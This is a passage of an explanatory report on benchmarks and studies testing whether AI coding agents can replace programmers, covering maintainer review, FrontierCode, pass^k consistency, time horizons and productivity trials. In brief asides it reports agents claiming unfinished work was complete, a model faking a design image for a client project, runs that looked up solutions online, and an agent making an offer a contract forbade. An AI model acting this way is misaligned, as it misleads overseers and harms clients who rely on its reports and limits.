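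Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Few customers would consider this a failure, but it counts as one under the strict rule.

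When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Every model still failed on the most complex programs, as The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports. A single run on one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard now uses only medium and large programs and limits each attempt to seven days, so newer scores are not comparable with the 56%.

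So an older model could rebuild a program about five times as large as the average SWE-CoWork change, almost without error. The amount of code is evidently not the main obstacle. In MirrorCode, the agent can compare its output with the right answer at every step and correct mistakes until they match. In SWE-CoWork, it has no such reference and can consider the work finished when it isn't.

Other differences also favour MirrorCode. The agent starts with an empty project, so it doesn't have to fit its code into existing code. The programs are also public, so the models probably saw the original code in training. Epoch AI looked for signs of memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs without these signs and failed on some with them. It concludes that memorisation was not the main factor but can't rule out that it helped.

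Some paid work, such as rewriting an old program in a new programming language without changing its behaviour, resembles MirrorCode. But for most new software, there is no existing program that programmers can run to check every question about what the software should do.

### How far simulated colleagues can be trusted

One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all the colleagues in SWE-CoWork, and Cornelißen notes that the paper does not examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. They probably would, since a real colleague might mention something the agent forgot to ask about, or notice halfway through that the agent is building the wrong thing. Real people can also be vague, mistaken or tired of questions, so simulation could make the work either harder or easier.

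*SWE-Together* (2026), which recreates real coding sessions with a simulated user, reports similar limits. The simulated user can't interrupt the agent mid-turn, edit a file or look at the screen. The benchmark also works best when the user's goals are clear, so it covers few of the open-ended requests that make real assignments difficult.

In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) took 75 tasks from existing benchmarks and had a simulated developer reveal the requirements gradually while inspecting the agent's work. The best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved about 50% of the tasks when given complete descriptions, but only about 25% when the requirements emerged in conversation. The conversations also cost two to three and a half times as much.

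The developer's manner made some difference. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled the developer on a common type of real user, who writes short messages and keeps finding fault. When they replaced it with a neutral user who gave requirements when asked, Opus 4.8 rose from 22.7% to 29.3%. This is only five more tasks out of 75, but four of the five models improved.

About 12% of the causes that the researchers assigned to failed runs were requirements that the simulated developer never mentioned, which was not the agents' fault. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements were much more common, at about a third each.

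Unrealistic simulated colleagues can't be the main reason GPT-6 Astra completed so few SWE-CoWork assignments, though they may have lowered its test scores. In the experiment with complete requirements, it did not need the colleagues and still completed only 8 assignments.

A person would also struggle under the same conditions. To write 3,000 lines in eight hours, a programmer would have to write more than six lines a minute without a break, while working in an unfamiliar project and needing time for questions. The scores are good evidence that these agents could not work unsupervised on such assignments, but not that a human programmer would have finished more of them by the same deadline.

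### Newer models and simulated workdays

Most of these results predate the strongest models of November 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 led in SWE-CoWork and the project-takeover study, and the strongest models in SWE-Clar were from the same generation or slightly older. The MirrorCode and SWE-Interact results come from models current in June. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra might do considerably better on all of these tests.

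Some evidence for this comes from outside programming. In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. The agent has routine duties and a project it can finish only by getting colleagues in other departments to do their parts, while new events keep changing its priorities. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing the rules prohibit.

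Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved less than 20%. These non-coding tasks depend on keeping track of unfinished work, which Claude Opus 5.5 did poorly in SWE-CoWork. A model that can do this for a whole day would probably also lose track of fewer requirements in a software assignment, though it might not implement them correctly.

A success rate of 69.6% is also some way below what an employer expects of a person. If each day's outcome were independent, the agent would succeed on all five days of a working week about 16% of the time.

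Tests on an organisation's own work avoid the problem of simulated colleagues. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

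## What human reviewers accept

In a March 2026 METR study, maintainers of real projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The models in that study dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer models come closer to maintainers' standards, but the best one scores only about 49% on the latest version of a benchmark built around those standards. On a set of paid freelance projects, human judges rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's 41% of the time.

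### What a maintainer checks

If an agent fixes the Django bug in which generated display methods overwrote the programmer's own, but also renames variables and rearranges the file, a maintainer would probably ask it to undo the extra edits even if the tests pass. Reviewers have to read every changed line, and unrelated changes make the important ones harder to see.

Maintainers care how code is written because they will have to look after it. If a project already has a function for reading dates, a change that adds a second one may work perfectly, but a programmer who later fixes a mistake in the first may not know that the second exists. A change can also affect software outside the project. Thousands of other programs may rely on a library function's default behavior, and the library's own tests don't cover those programs.

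Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, worked with maintainers to turn such concerns into grading criteria. Besides solving the problem without breaking anything, a change should pass the project's automatic style checks, touch only what it needs to and be readable. Any new tests should fail on the old code, as a benchmark's fail-to-pass tests do.

### METR's review of changes that passed the tests

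METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation generator Sphinx, and one of the testing tool pytest. All three projects are in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests accept some wrong changes and reject some correct ones. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI agents, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged years before. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025).

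The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it, although they may have recognised some of the human changes. They couldn't run the project's tests, but they knew the changes had passed an automatic grader. The review was more lenient than a real one because METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which the agents hadn't been told to write.

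METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the benchmark's tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where an acceptable change had failed the tests. Other researchers have found that overly strict tests are more common than that in the benchmark as a whole, so the assumption may be slightly unfair to the agents.

### Adjusting for disagreement between reviewers

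The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ in what they insist on, and a project's standards can change over the years. The disagreement seems to have been mostly about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% ready on average.

METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate that good work was likely to get from these reviewers, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 60 and has 34 changes accepted, dividing 34% by 68% gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 50%. The adjustment narrows the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer from 26 percentage points to 10.

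On average, acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores with the adjustment and about 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58 of every 100 tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23 of those changes, or 33 after the adjustment. The maintainers therefore rejected about six in ten passing changes, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR summarises the adjusted rejection rate as roughly half.

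The adjustment rests on only 47 reviews, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap is large even at the low end of that range, but the exact share of rejected changes is not well established.

The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, with Sphinx at 23. Since only one person reviewed the pytest changes, it is impossible to tell whether the project has stricter standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

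METR also estimated the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Each figure is uncertain because most of the tasks are similar in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

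### Why maintainers sent changes back

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes were badly written, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. Others fixed the reported problem but broke something else, and some did not fix the problem properly. The last two kinds are false acceptances, like those Wang and colleagues found by running more tests, but tests of a program's behaviour would not reveal that it is badly written.

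The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes. On many of the tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4's code was rejected for poor quality instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models of the time. A company that switched from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 for its higher test score might have found that it could use little more of the code.

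### How much the study shows about replacement

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes. It compared an agent's first draft with the final, merged version of a human change. Human programmers usually revise their work after a review, but each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments. An agent could probably fix many of the quality problems in a few minutes, and clearer instructions might have prevented some of them.

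This is a good reason not to treat the study as a measure of what agents can achieve with help. It matters less to whether agents can replace programmers, because a skilled person has to read the change, work out what is wrong and explain it. If a maintainer has to do this for half the changes that pass the tests, a person still has to judge the code the agent writes.

The sample was also very small, with four maintainers from 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects. The tasks were small too, and the human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. Larger tasks give an agent more chances to duplicate code or break a convention, so the gap might be wider on those tasks.

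The age of the models is a more serious limitation. METR found that acceptance rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. Among only the leading models, the difference shrinks to about 4 points, well within the margin of error. METR does not appear to have repeated the study with models from 2026. The closest evidence about those models comes from benchmarks meant to grade code by a maintainer's standards.

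### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, which Cognition released in June 2026, began with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on testing and style. It has to infer the maintainer's other requirements from the code.

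A change scores zero if it fails a blocker, a criterion that the maintainer would insist on before merging it. Failing a less serious criterion, such as readability, only lowers the score.

One task comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the error output, and use it everywhere the program prints one. For warnings of more than one line, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code like this:

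```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

The second line bypasses the new function and prints directly to the error output. The user sees the right text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if the maintainers later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the first half of the warning would go to the file and the second half would still appear on the screen. The task was meant to route all warnings through one function, and the maintainer required this to be fixed before the code could be merged.

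A maintainer who found this problem in a real review would probably leave a one-line comment, and the agent would correct it. FrontierCode gives a zero instead, so, like METR's study, it measures first drafts.

Some criteria need special grading methods. To check that a change stays within scope, the software can limit which files the agent edits and how many lines it adds. When a correct solution uses different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to match. Another language model reviews the code for qualities such as style.

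FrontierCode thus measures whether changes meet conditions that maintainers wrote in advance, not whether a maintainer accepted them. A reviewer might object to something the conditions don't cover, or let a minor breach pass. To test the criteria, each task's writer tried to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then to get a valid but unusual one accepted. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check this figure.

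Scores rose quickly. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch, 13.4%. Claude Fable 5 soon reached 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Version 1.1 followed, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that it gives zero to any run that unfairly used the internet to look up a solution. For version 2.0, released in October 2026, Cognition made the criteria stricter and chose larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Cognition published these scores for both versions:

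| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models score within eight points of each other on version 1.1. On version 2.0, the top two each score about ten points lower, and the other four each drop by at least 19. A model that nearly matches the leaders on moderately demanding changes can evidently do much worse than they do on larger changes judged by stricter reviewers.

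Cognition sells coding agents and trains its own model, SWE-2, so it has an interest in how this benchmark turns out. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the model as scoring within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 at a much lower cost. SWE-2 has the lowest score of the six on version 2.0, which makes deliberate favouritism seem unlikely. But the drop raises the question of how far SWE-2's earlier score depended on its developers' familiarity with the kind of task in version 1.1.

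Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score on version 2.0 to 49.1% in November 2026, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A change that fails a blocker scores zero and no change scores more than 100%, so the model must have cleared every blocker on at least 49% of its attempts. The share is probably somewhat higher, since few changes are likely to meet every minor criterion as well.

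Spending more on each attempt did not always raise the score. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" setting. The most expensive setting cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than the one below it. Repeated reasoning may be less useful for guessing a maintainer's preferences than for solving a contest problem, where the model can check its answer against examples.

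### Senior SWE-Bench

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* assesses both correctness and what its designers call taste. Its instructions read like a message from a colleague. One example is 639 characters long and names no functions, files or other parts of the code, while the SWE-Bench Pro description shown beside it is 6,008 characters long and names about 39. An AI agent writes tests to fit each submitted solution, including the names it uses.

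To count as a "tasteful solve", a change has to satisfy six conditions:

- It passes the benchmark's fixed checks.
- It passes the tests that the AI agent wrote for it.
- It scores more than half the marks on a list of quality criteria.
- Its measure of bloat, or unnecessary code, is below 2×.
- It scores more than 2 out of 5 for following the codebase's practices.
- It scores more than 2 out of 5 for taste relative to other work.

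The fifth condition checks for conformity. Snorkel AI bases the quality measures on practices it has observed in each codebase. For example, if a project always reports errors through one shared function, an agent would be expected to do the same without being told. The correctness checks can also test for an unstated practice if the software needs it to work properly.

Claude Opus 4.8 led the mid-2026 leaderboard with 24.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%. The thresholds for taste are not very high, but a change has to meet all of them and also be correct. The combined score doesn't separate changes that failed because they were wrong from those that failed because they were clumsy. These three models are also about two generations behind the best of November 2026, and FrontierCode scores rose a great deal over the same period.

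### Comparing AI work with a professional's

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a paying client would accept an AI agent's work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork. Each has a written brief, any files the client supplied and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few cost more than $10,000.

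Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. They judge the work as a whole because the researchers found that an agent could meet a detailed list of requirements and still fall short of professional standards. If the professional's version has small flaws, the evaluators forgive similar flaws in the agent's. They agreed with one another about 94% of the time.

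In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as empty files or an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

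Some of the early increase came from giving the agents more resources. In 2025, an attempt cost $2.34 on average. For the 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and $150 per project, and supplied a computer with more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would, until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. This improved the results, which suggests that agents can find and fix some faults in first drafts without human help.

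Programming makes up only a minority of the projects. Of the index's 23 categories, only web development and game development are mainly programming, though a few others, such as data extraction, may involve some. Much of the rest is animation, architecture, graphic design and audio. Mazeika and colleagues left out mobile apps, desktop apps and the server side of websites (back-end development) because evaluators could not easily judge such work in a web browser. The 41.3% is therefore not a success rate for programmers' work, and it provides almost no evidence about changes to large existing systems.

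Agents may well do better on the programming projects than on the index as a whole. Even in 2025, some of their few successes were interactive charts for the web, which need little besides code. In projects that mix programming with design, the design could be the problem. For example, some agents built web games that worked but had amateurish graphics.

The index also shows that an AI judge calibrated on older models can be too generous to newer ones. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automatic judge to match human verdicts on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, when people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, when people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model. FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench also rely partly on AI judges, which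 may be too generous to newer models as well. Their errors may be smaller, because reading a code change is easier for a language model than operating design software.

Human judges may also have become less reliable as the work improved. In 2025, they spent about 11 minutes on each comparison, which was enough because the mistakes were often glaring. A hidden fault in a program is much harder to find in that time than an empty file. Mazeika and colleagues expected better work to take longer to assess and lead to more disagreement.

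There is no human score to compare with the 41.3%. The researchers kept only projects in which the professional's work was good enough for a client to accept, so the professional succeeds by definition. A second freelancer who received the same brief and couldn't ask the client questions would presumably fail on some projects. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so a fair human score on the index might be well below 100%.

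## Consistency across repeated runs and the need for supervision

Most scores for AI agents are averages over many tasks. An employer also needs to know whether an agent that succeeds at a task once would succeed at it again. In a November 2026 benchmark of difficult programming tasks, the two leading models earned full marks on about a quarter of their runs, but one did so on all five attempts at only 9 of the 100 tasks, and the other at only 15. With results this uneven, somebody has to check the work, and whether the agent saves any labour depends largely on how long that takes.

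### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts succeed, can be estimated from repeated runs. If c of a model's n runs pass, then:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

As with pass@k, C(n, k) counts the ways to choose k runs out of n, and here C(c, k) counts the choices in which every run passed. Suppose a model passes 7 runs out of 10. Of the 120 ways to choose three runs, 35 contain only passing runs, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29%. All three runs failed in one of the 120, so pass@3 is 119/120, or about 99%.

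| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 93% | 47% |
| 3 | 99% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 8% |

Cubing the observed 70% would give a pass^3 of 34%. This kind of shortcut makes pass^k too high on average, though it makes pass@k too low. For example, if a model's true success rate is 50%, its pass^3 is 12.5%. Two samples with observed rates of 40% and 60% would give cubes of 6.4% and 21.6%. These average 14%, because the lucky sample raises the cube by more than the unlucky one lowers it.

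Pass@3 matters only if someone can pick out the successful attempt. When nobody checks, the single-run success rate is the chance that one job is right, and pass^k is the chance that the same kind of job is right all k times. A company that has an agent update its payroll program each month would care about pass^12, the chance that all twelve updates in a year are right.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote the tasks for projects they knew well, along with solutions they did not publish. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

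Each task typically has about ten weighted criteria, nearly all of them checked automatically. An agent earns partial credit for the criteria it meets, but failing an essential one caps its score. With a cap of 60%, for example, a change that meets criteria worth 85% but misses an essential one gets 60%. On some tasks, breaking a basic rule, such as the rule against changing the project's own tests, reduces the score to zero.

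| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
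| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved more in all five runs. An employer who can check results well might therefore prefer Opus 5.5, and one who can't might prefer GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 solved 38 tasks in some runs but not all, averaging 2.3 successes out of five on these, so one success did not reliably predict another.

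A stable average can hide variation on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score changed less than any other model's from one round of runs to the next, but its scores on individual tasks varied the most. Each time, it did better on some tasks and worse on others, and the differences cancelled out.

Some of the variation comes from random token sampling, and *SWE-rebench* (2025) notes that an agent may recover from a mistake in one run and not in another. Other failures occur on every run. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a program that manages queues of work, Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while the much weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Comparing several runs of Opus 5.5 might not have exposed the problem.

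Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models, so agents should do considerably better on ordinary work. They did not measure how often a second engineer would earn full credit. The scoring was generous in one respect, because the researchers discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash. An employer would probably count an unfinished run as a failure.

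### Consistency in office work

Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap outside programming with *CoworkerBench*, a benchmark of 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations. Language models play the agent's colleagues. The work itself is easy, and the difficulty is in dealing with these colleagues. Each model attempted each day three times and had to pass every check.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding on 68.2% of single runs. It solved 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% in all three runs. If its chance of success had been 68.2% on every task, it would have solved about 97% at least once and 32% in all three runs. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, but it still solved about a third of all the tasks in some runs and not in others.

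In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a show. The advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, says the agent must not offer a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra followed this rule in one of three runs. In one of the other two, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it. Mistakes in code are often easier to contain than mistakes in messages, because a programmer can usually undo a bad code change before customers receive it.

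These results don't show that people are more reliable. Professionals who did some of the same workdays without AI passed every check on only 6.2% of those days. That figure is probably far too low for people in their own jobs, because these professionals had to learn about an unfamiliar company on a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. Barres and colleagues also kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, which lowers the agents' scores.

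### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's time horizons show how much the demand for reliability limits what a model can do. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

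*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was almost 11 times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that earlier models' 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons.

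An employer might want a success rate of 99%. Extending the same curve to that level would give Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds, though this is not a meaningful estimate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on details of the method. Still, the extrapolation illustrates that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right almost every time.

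Horizons have grown quickly since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still five to eleven times shorter, GPT-6 Astra would succeed four times in five on tasks of about four to eight hours. This estimate is rough, but it would be a large advance on 27 minutes.

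A model with a 50% success rate can succeed on the same half of the tasks every time, or on each task about half the time. METR found a mix of the two when it tested GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager could hand over the first group with little supervision, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks those are.

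METR cautions against treating time horizons as lengths of ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people who do them are new to the material, like a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows a project would often be faster. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

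The exact figures are uncertain too. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, as METR's Ajeya Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR has few very long tasks and often has to estimate how long they would take a person.

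*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. Different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The evidence for rapid growth is strong, but a model's exact horizon is too uncertain to plan a project around.

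### When checking costs more than it saves

An unreliable agent can still save labour if checking its work is quick. Suppose a task would take a programmer four hours. Describing it to an agent takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 45. If the result is wrong, the programmer discards it and does the task by hand. With a success rate of p, the expected human time in hours is:

1 + (1 − p) × 4

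The agent saves time only if more than a quarter of its attempts succeed. If checking took two hours and 45 minutes, more than three quarters would have to succeed.

The employer could also skip the check. If a mistake that reaches customers takes 40 hours to fix, the expected time is 0.25 + 40 × (1 − p) hours. The table assumes that checking catches every mistake and that the programmer's own work is always correct.

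| Agent's success rate | Human hours with checking | Human hours without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 32.3 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 20.3 |
| 90% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

In this example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time saves most of the programmer's work when someone checks its output, but wastes time otherwise. Skipping the check is better only when the success rate is above about 98%. That threshold would be lower for a throwaway script and much higher for software that controls a medical device.

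In practice, checks also miss mistakes. Passing tests is not enough, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the changes that passed. The agent's own report cannot safely replace checking either, since agents in SWE-CoWork reported work as complete when it was not.

Another model can check the work with little human effort, but it needs specific checks to do this well. Barres and colleagues asked five models to read 446 runs from CoworkerBench and decide whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them recognised only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. In the television task, the models approved both days with the unauthorised offer every time, and many of their explanations described the offer and called it appropriate. When a model had a list of specific checks, its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on about 95% of 150 runs. People had to write and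 review those lists, so some of the work shifted from checking results to defining what a good result is.

### Randomised trials with programmers

Experiments with programmers include the time spent on supervision, because they measure all the time a person spends on a task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who did 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%.

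Tasks plausibly took between 2% and 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The result applies to people who knew their projects very well and used tools from early 2025. The more lasting lesson may be that people who save time on typing can fail to notice how much time they spend on instructions, waiting and corrections.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

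METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours without it. AI would save the most time on such tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

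An outside analysis of the same data, TFD's *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This supports METR's suspicion that leaving out such tasks lowered the result, though the analysis can't show by how much.

Programmers report much larger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. The two can differ because AI makes it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart that a project hardly needs. METR doubts even the lower figures, partly because the developers in its first trial had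 misjudged the effect so badly. It also examined seven people who reported especially large gains. It could see the work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Newer models seem to save more time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since everyone used AI, the result shows the difference between the two models, not the total benefit of using one. The task was also easy to check by timing the program.

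None of these studies directly tested whether models can replace programmers. An 18% saving leaves 82% of the human work, but this estimate comes from 2025 tools and a sample that missed some of the most suitable tasks.

### Who writes the code and who answers for it

AI companies have handed more of their coding to models than the developers in these trials did. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

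Anthropic sells Claude and so benefits from such figures, but they are plausible given how well current models write code. They measure who wrote the code, not how much human work remained. If an engineer plans a change, rejects two versions and accepts the third, the model has written all of the code, but the engineer may still have spent hours on the change.

With a 45-fold increase in code, engineers can hardly read it all as closely as they did in 2024, so they presumably rely more on tests, other models and spot checks. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress. A METR study in November suggested that AI might be about doubling the speed of Anthropic's AI research progress, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That would be a very large effect, but much smaller than the increase in code.

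### Checkable and open-ended work

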